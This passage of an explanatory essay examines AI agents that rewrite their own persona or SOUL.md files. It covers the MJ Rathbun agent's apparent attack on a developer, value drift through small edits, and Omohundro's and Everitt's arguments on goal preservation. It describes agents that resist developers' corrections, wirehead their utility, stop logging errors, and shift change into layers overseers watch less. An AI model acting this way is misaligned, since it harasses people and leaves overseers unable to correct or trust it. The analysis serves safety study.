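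The free-speech line supports both versions. It is one of the lines the operator couldn't date, but it contains the misspelling "ammendment", one of the clearest signs of human writing. Perhaps the operator wrote the line and forgot, or wasn't fully candid. The agent could also have copied the misspelling from a message or post.

In the copy of the file that Shambaugh published, "Don't stand down" is the only line with curly apostrophes. By the test he applied to the operator's statement, this suggests that a person wrote the line, or at least that it was pasted from somewhere else. This is weak evidence, because models can produce curly apostrophes and copying can change them, but it counts slightly against the idea that the agent came up with the line through its own reflections.

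Machine-like prose doesn't show that a file drifted, either. The lines about strong opinions, brevity and swearing cover the same topics as the "Molty prompt", OpenClaw's ready-made request for a rewrite. If that prompt was already circulating in early February, the operator could have pasted it in once and received much of this file in a single revision. The agent would then have made the edit at the operator's request, with most of the ideas coming from OpenClaw's developers.

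The agent also published its SOUL.md, in a post about its configuration. Its copy matches the operator's but lacks the last several lines, which contain an invitation for the agent to change the file. The agent commented on the file's authorship: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

Shambaugh thinks the truth is most likely somewhere between the two versions. In this scenario, the operator put in several lines, the agent made some edits and additions, and the operator supervised it only loosely. The resulting file was "primed for drama", and the agent attacked him without specific orders.

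### How the case became an example of drift

Nobody can measure drift in this file, because the public has seen only one version of it. Comparing it with OpenClaw's template doesn't solve this, because the operator may have replaced the template on the first day. By the operator's account, the agent had been running for little more than a week when it attacked Shambaugh. That was enough time for many revisions, but it isn't evidence that the agent made any.

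In his second post, Shambaugh described self-editing as entirely possible but said he didn't know with confidence that it had happened. In the third, he still considered both explanations possible.

Later accounts have been less cautious. Wilson and colleagues write that agents with write access may edit their own SOUL.md, "producing documented cases of personality drift and emergent hostile behavior". Their only source is Shambaugh's first post, which he wrote before the operator released the file. They were still sensible to deny their own agents write access, but the MJ Rathbun case is a documented instance of hostile behaviour and does not prove personality drift. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the agent's involvement only as alleged.

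Anyone studying what self-editing does to an agent's character needs to know who wrote the lines. If the operator wrote them, MJ Rathbun is an example of an agent following a combative persona, and the case adds nothing to the evidence on drift. The distinction may not matter much to the victim. Shambaugh argues that personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace, whether an operator orders it or an agent does it unprompted.

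### The record that would have settled it

In his third post, Shambaugh asked whoever was running the agent for the history of its SOUL.md. Dated versions would have shown whether "Don't stand down" was there on the first day, was added later but before the attack, or was added after it.

To identify who wrote the line, an investigator would need the agent's session transcripts as well as the versions. A tool call that wrote the line would show that the agent made the edit, and the messages before it would show whether the operator asked for it. If the line appeared between two versions with no matching tool call, the operator or another program must have added it. The posts and web pages the agent read before the edit might show where it found the idea. The transcripts would also show any order to attack Shambaugh.

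With every edit, Pip's scaffold could automatically record the time, the old and new wording, which agent or person made the change, the request that prompted it and the texts in the context window. It should keep this log where Pip can't edit it. An engineer who found "I act fast and fix mistakes afterwards" in December could then trace it to Ruth's complaint about a single reminder.

Even a complete history would show only who wrote a line, not whether the line had any effect. To test whether "Don't stand down" affected MJ Rathbun's behavior, someone would have to replay the rejection with and without it on the model the agent was using that night. Fraile Navarro could run such replays for Paul because he knew Paul's model and could reconstruct its prompt, but the AI Incident Database lists MJ Rathbun's model as unknown.

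## Whether an agent should rewrite its own values

With a complete log, the engineer could see who changed Pip's persona block, but she would still have to decide whether Pip should be able to change it. Agents like Pip probably don't meet the conditions of an old argument in AI theory that she has little to fear. According to that argument, an agent with goals will protect them without anyone's help.

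### The argument that agents protect their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would try to keep their goals as they are. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) puts this in terms of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), supplies the steps:

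1. An agent takes the actions that it expects to do most for its goals.
2. Some of those actions change the agent itself, and may change its goals.
3. An agent with different goals would act differently from then on, and would usually achieve less of what the present agent wants.
4. The agent judges such a change by the goals it has now.
5. It will therefore expect the change to turn out badly, and will avoid it.

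Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now values, so it has good reason not to listen. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later post on his website, describes a chess robot that resists an owner who wants it to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

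The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The book-loving agent can foresee that it would be perfectly content as an arsonist, but that contentment doesn't count in favour of the change, because the agent now wants books to survive.

Omohundro supports the first step, an assumption about how agents work, with a theorem from economics. Others can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and remove such inconsistencies in themselves, and to spell out their goals so that later versions pursue them.

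Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. An agent might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies so that they believe its threats. The 2013 post adds that a system may trade away some of its goals to avoid losing all of them. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a company's products, and a defeated military system might prefer a partial change to destruction. Pip could face a mild version of this if it expected Ruth to replace it with a less careful service unless it sped up. Giving up some caution might then be the best way to keep any in the theatre's emails.

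### When the argument holds

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. In one version of their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent values a course of action by adding up the utility it expects:

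value = E[*u*(step 1) + γ*u*(step 2) + γ²*u*(step 3) + …]

E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The formula does not specify which utility function scores the later steps, or whether the agent realises that a changed version of itself will act differently.

Suppose an agent called Pip is deciding whether to replace "I double-check before acting" with "I act fast", and has ten equally important emails to handle. A checked email is worth 0.9 and a rushed one 0.6 when judged by accuracy. A rushed email is worth 1 when judged by speed. The numbers are invented, but the three ways of reasoning come from the paper.

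| Kind of agent | What it expects to do after the edit | Standard it applies to those emails | Value of keeping the line | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Rush | Accuracy | 9 | 6 |
| Hedonistic | Rush | Speed | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Go on checking | Accuracy | 9 | 9 |

A realistic Pip does not change the line. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. It can still make changes that do no harm by that standard, such as making its code run faster.

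If Pip is hedonistic, it makes the edit because it scores its future by the standard it will have then. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The agent uses the bug, and then has a perfect score and no reason to play well. At worst, it cares only about surviving to keep that score, and nobody can easily stop it.

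An ignorant Pip expects to behave the same way under either text, so it sees no difference between the two options and might damage itself by accident.

If its developers gave the realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake, for the same reason that it won't change the function on its own. Pip's owner should therefore want an agent that leaves its values alone but lets her change them. Omohundro's argument gives her reason to expect only the first of these.

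The proof also assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and knows what each modification will do. It doesn't cover an agent that keeps its goals but tampers with the evidence about whether it is achieving them. For example, if Pip cared about accuracy but measured it by its own error log, it could stop logging errors without changing its persona block.

### When the goals are in a text file

Foresight is the condition Pip is least likely to meet. It rewrote its line in response to a complaint, and Letta's software doesn't make a model predict how it would handle next month's emails under the new wording. The prediction would be difficult anyway, because a general line such as "I act fast" seems to affect different models differently. If Pip assumes the line only describes it and won't change what it does, it is reasoning like the ignorant agent.

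The model reads the old version of the text when it writes the new one, so the old version also influences how Pip judges the edit. This fits the fourth step, which requires the agent to judge a change by its present values. But at the next revision, Pip judges by the new version. In the proof this does no harm, because a perfectly rational agent never picks a successor that is even slightly worse by the original standard. A language model is less exact. If each revision preserved 99% of the previous version's values, a hundred revisions would preserve about 37% of the original values.

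It also isn't clear that an agent treats the persona text as its goals. If the agent has anything like goals, they may lie mostly in its trained character, and the persona would then be a tool it can adjust to serve them. Omohundro argued that a system unable to change its source code might build an interpreted layer on top of it and change that instead. An identity file is roughly such a layer, except that the developers supply it. On this reading, the argument implies that an agent will protect its trained values and rewrite its file whenever that serves them.

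An agent could also treat the file as a description that it should keep accurate. *EvoClaw*, an add-on that manages changes to an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md, is mostly designed for this. Its manual tells the agent to propose a change when a line no longer matches its behaviour or beliefs, and warns that "An inaccurate SOUL is worse than a frequently-updated one." An agent that follows this advice will tend to delete a commitment because it has stopped keeping it, whereas one that treated the same line as a goal would try to behave better.

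### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) uses a thought experiment to show how an agent that protects its values at every step can still lose them. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he knows he would kill people and doesn't want them to die. So far, he behaves as Omohundro predicts.

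Someone then offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist with 99% of his reluctance, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

Suppose Gandhi is always willing to become up to five points less reluctant than he currently is, but no more. At 100, he wants to stop at 95 with $5 million. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95 and doesn't mind going to 90. At 90, he doesn't mind going to 85. After a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left, and Alexander imagines him rampaging through the streets of Delhi.

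None of these Gandhis made a mistake by his own standards. Each accepts any change that lowers his reluctance by at most 5. The Gandhi at 100 would accept a drop to 95, and the Gandhi at 95 would accept a drop to 90, but the Gandhi at 100 would refuse a drop straight to 90. The original Gandhi would have refused the whole series if offered it as a single pill.

Alexander's remedy is to build a fence at a Schelling point, an arbitrary place on the slope that stands out enough to mark a limit. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is useful because after five pills Gandhi will want to move the fence from 95 percent to 90. A limit that Pip writes in its own persona block is like the oath, and one that the engineer enforces in software is like the arrangement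 with the friend.

Pip's values could shift gradually in much the same way. Say its persona block tells it to ask before emailing more than 50 people, and each version of Pip sees no harm in raising the limit by 50. After seven revisions the limit is 400, the number of names on the theatre's list, so Pip never asks again. The January version, whose text still mentioned the draft it had sent to 400 people, would have accepted a limit of 100 but rejected one of 400.

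### How to tell a slide from learning

A long series of small changes can also be ordinary learning. A new assistant who asks about everything in the first week and almost nothing a year later has usually learned the job, even if nobody would have trusted them to work that way at the start.

According to Alexander, real slippery slopes resemble Gandhi's when changing the rules also changes people's opinion of how the rules should change. This helps to sort the lines in a persona block by whether they affect how Pip judges later edits. "Ruth doesn't need to see routine reminders" is a claim about Ruth, and Pip can withdraw it if she objects. "Speed matters more than accuracy" changes what Pip will accept as a reason for the next revision.

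In Everitt and colleagues' model, a learning program whose choices change with experience hasn't modified itself, as long as the same underlying rule governs how it responds to experience. Pip's block could contain such a rule: "After ten reminders without a correction, send routine ones without asking. After any mistake, ask again." Pip's conduct would then change over the year while the text stayed the same. The rule can also make Pip more careful, whereas Gandhi's pills change him in only one direction.

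It also helps to look at what the agent got in return for the change. A million dollars is a reason to take a pill, but it isn't evidence about whether killing is wrong. Ruth's "Perfect, thank you" is partly evidence, since it shows that she likes being left alone. But it also rewards skipping the checks, and it doesn't show whether they prevent mistakes. If Pip's checks caught no errors for a year, that would be a better reason to drop them than Ruth's thanks over the same period.

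Unlike Gandhi, the engineer can consult the original. She could give the model the January persona block, show it the December version and the records from the months between, and ask whether the whole change is justified. If it said yes, that would suggest Pip had learned something.

The engineer's test has limits. The January text may have been poor to begin with, and an agent that protected its goals perfectly would reject any change to them, even an improvement. Later versions of Pip wrote the records and chose what to include. The model might also agree with whatever answer she seems to want. But she would at least be judging the total change from January to December, which Pip never did while revising one step at a time.

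### Arguments for and against write access

The most practical reason to let an agent edit its values is that whoever wrote the first version didn't know the job. In the coding experiment by Liang and colleagues, letting agents edit their values helped those whose starting values suited the task badly and hurt those whose starting values suited it well. An owner who copied a template therefore has more to gain from allowing edits than one who carefully wrote and tested her own text.

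Write access also lets an agent correct a false self-description. If Pip hasn't double-checked anything for months, a persona block that lists double-checking as a habit will mislead Ruth and anyone else who reads it. The agent can remove the mismatch by changing either the text or its conduct, but it should change the text only if the new conduct is acceptable. If a hospital's nurses have stopped washing their hands, for example, the hospital should keep the rule and get them to follow it again.

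*EvoClaw* only partly addresses this. The manual's reflection questions include whether the gap between text and reality is worth closing, and whether the agent wants to be the kind of agent that its experiences are making it. Yet all five triggers the manual lists for a proposal lead to changes in the text, and none leads the agent to change its conduct to fit the existing text.

Supporters of write access can also argue that if an agent changes with experience, it may as well do so in a file that anyone can compare with earlier versions, rather than in weights that nobody can read. Tallam gives illustrative observability scores of 1 out of 1 for the self-description, 0.55 for memory and 0.15 for the weights. Locking the file could lead the agent to adapt through its notes instead, where an overseer is less likely to notice the change.

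Tallam gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that visibility. When overseers watch one layer of an agent more closely than the others, pressure on the agent to change tends to act through the layers they watch less. A stable self-description is then no longer good evidence that the agent is stable. This applies equally to read-only and writable files, so it is a stronger argument against inspecting only the file than against giving the agent write access.

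#### The self-description as a constitution

Tallam's main objection to treating these edits lightly rests on how quickly they can take effect. A person who announces that he will be bold from now on still has to act differently, which takes time, and meanwhile other people can object or hold him to what he said before. An agent that rereads its self-description every session doesn't give them that time. Tallam concludes that such a self-description works more like a constitution than an aspiration, because it governs whatever the agent does afterwards.

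The edit also complicates responsibility. The theatre agreed to use an assistant that checks its emails. By December, the assistant is working under instructions that it chose for itself and nobody at the theatre approved. Tallam worries that each choice may have been reasonable when the agent made it, even though nobody authorised the result.

Tallam's comparison can be extended to the amendment process. Most countries make their constitution harder to amend than an ordinary law, but under OpenClaw's default settings, an agent edits its SOUL.md with the same tool it uses for ordinary files, such as a shopping list.

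A defender of write access can reply that a persona file often doesn't govern an agent's behavior as a constitution must, since Tallam accepts that training still tends to outweigh shallow edits. The objection to write access is strongest against a specific instruction such as "Never ask before sending" and much weaker against a self-description such as "I am bold".

However, the protection from training may not last. Tallam describes a threshold at which an agent's output becomes part of the data used to update its own weights. Pip's bold persona would produce a year of hasty emails, and a model trained on them could become hasty regardless of its persona block. Training would then reinforce the persona edit instead of limiting its effects.

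#### Losing the original standard

An agent that rewrites its values also rewrites the standard for judging the change. If the December text puts speed first, Pip's unchecked emails look like a success, and a reviewer who compares Pip's conduct with the current text will find no conflict.

The engineer can address much of this objection with almost no effort by keeping the January text where Pip can't edit it and judging later conduct against it. MICROVERSE went further and showed agents their original profile at every decision. But someone still has to make the comparison and have the authority to act on it, and by December Ruth may prefer the new Pip.

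### Three ways to set the permissions

Letta's default settings and OpenClaw's default template let the agent edit its self-description freely, although in OpenClaw the agent is supposed to tell the user when it does. This requires no effort from the owner and lets the agent adapt quickly, but it also means that only the latest version of the agent decides whether to make the next edit.

An owner can instead let the agent propose changes and have a person approve them. In the procedure *EvoClaw* describes, the agent logs its experiences and classifies each as routine, notable or pivotal. By default, it reflects after 20 routine experiences or two notable ones, and immediately after a pivotal one. To propose a change to SOUL.md, it writes out the exact old line, the new line, its reason and the experiences that led to the change. A log records the old and new wording of every change that takes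 effect.

However, a person approves every proposal only in "supervised" mode. In "autonomous" mode, which is the default, the agent applies its own proposals and notifies the person afterwards. The manual urges the agent not to censor itself when it makes proposals because a human controls which ones take effect, but that isn't true in the default mode. The manual also tells an agent that has reflected five times without proposing anything to ask itself whether it is being too timid.

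Human approval has weaknesses even when the owner switches it on. The manual recommends a five-minute cycle, which allows up to 288 reflections a day, and a busy owner may soon approve proposals without reading them. A reviewer who sees only the old line and the new one, like Gandhi at the sixth pill, is comparing each change with the previous version rather than the original. Pip's reviewer would probably be Ruth, whose impatience led to the edit. Review would work better if each proposal also showed the January wording, and if someone other than Ruth decided about safeguards.

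The strictest arrangement lets an agent read its values but not edit them, while the rest of its memory stays writable. Wilson and colleagues chose this for their agents on Moltbook, and Nous Research's guide to Hermes Agent assigns SOUL.md to the user. The arrangement prevents the agent from making even a small first change to its values. The owner can still correct them, which avoids the drawback of Everitt's realistic agent.

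Making an agent's values read-only can't stop it from writing equivalent changes in its notes, and in Tallam's first experiment, stored requests for speed largely outweighed a cautious self-description. Omohundro predicted more generally that a capable system would treat such barriers as problems to solve if its goals favoured a change. A read-only file also preserves any mistakes in the original until a person notices them.

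*EvoClaw* applies this arrangement line by line. Each line of SOUL.md is tagged CORE or MUTABLE, and the agent may never alter a core line. Scripts check that the core lines are intact, and under the manual, the agent must restore the old file if a check fails. But the agent runs these scripts itself, and the setting that determines whether a person must approve changes is in a file in the agent's workspace. Unless the owner restricts access to those files, the protection depends on the agent following the manual.

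Sorting the lines still seems the best approach for Pip, provided that software enforces the result. The rule about checking before a mass email, together with its reason, would be read-only, and only the engineer could change it. Pip could adjust its tone and the length of its messages freely, but could only propose changes to the lines in between. The division depends on how hard a mistake is to undo, since Pip can write a longer email next time but can't take back one that 400 people have received. Some lines will be hard to place. For example, "I keep my messages short" looks like a matter of style, but it could lead Pip to leave out a warning that the theatre has moved the show.

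### Whose values they are

*EvoClaw*'s manual tells the agent that SOUL.md is not a file the human wrote for it, and that "the soul belongs to you". But a person may well have written most of the file, and the manual doesn't explain why it would belong to the agent. Values could be an agent's own because it wrote them, because they describe it accurately, or because they guide what it does. These don't always coincide. For example, the line "Don't stand down" could have guided MJ Rathbun even if the agent's operator wrote it.

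It is just as hard to say what the agent is. Tallam models it as five layers, from pretraining to changes in the weights during use, and argues that its persistence has to be assessed both within each layer and across them. An owner can change several of these layers separately. If the theatre moves Pip's files to another model, the name, history and declared values stay, but they may affect the agent's choices differently. Kang and colleagues found that the same persona text changed one model's choices and had no measurable effect on two others. If the theatre keeps the model and replaces the files, the agent keeps Pip's trained habits but has a different recorded history. A change in the scaffold can also affect how the agent identifies itself. When a software fault left Paul's persona out of the prompt, the same model with the same conversation history identified itself as Claude.

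The argument about goal protection assumes that a single agent has the goals, foresees the change and decides whether to make it. With Pip, however, the line about checking is in a file, and the decision to edit it comes from a separate part, the model, which also runs many other agents with different files. Nothing in the model's training gave it a reason to care about the theatre's mailing list. Pip's concern for the list exists only when the model, the file and the notes are combined, and editing the file changes that combination.

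The same problem affects the engineer's plan to consult the January version, because she needs January's model as well as its text and notes. If the theatre switched models in June and the company has since withdrawn the old one, she can only give the January text to a different model. The answer may be sensible, but it won't come from the agent that wrote "I double-check before acting".

The theatre can set the permissions without settling any of this. It is responsible for the emails whichever layer causes a mistake, so it has good reason to decide who may change each layer, including the model. A read-only persona block doesn't protect against a new model that interprets the same words more loosely. Before the theatre switches models, the engineer should give the new one Pip's file and a test list of 400 addresses, and check whether it asks before sending.
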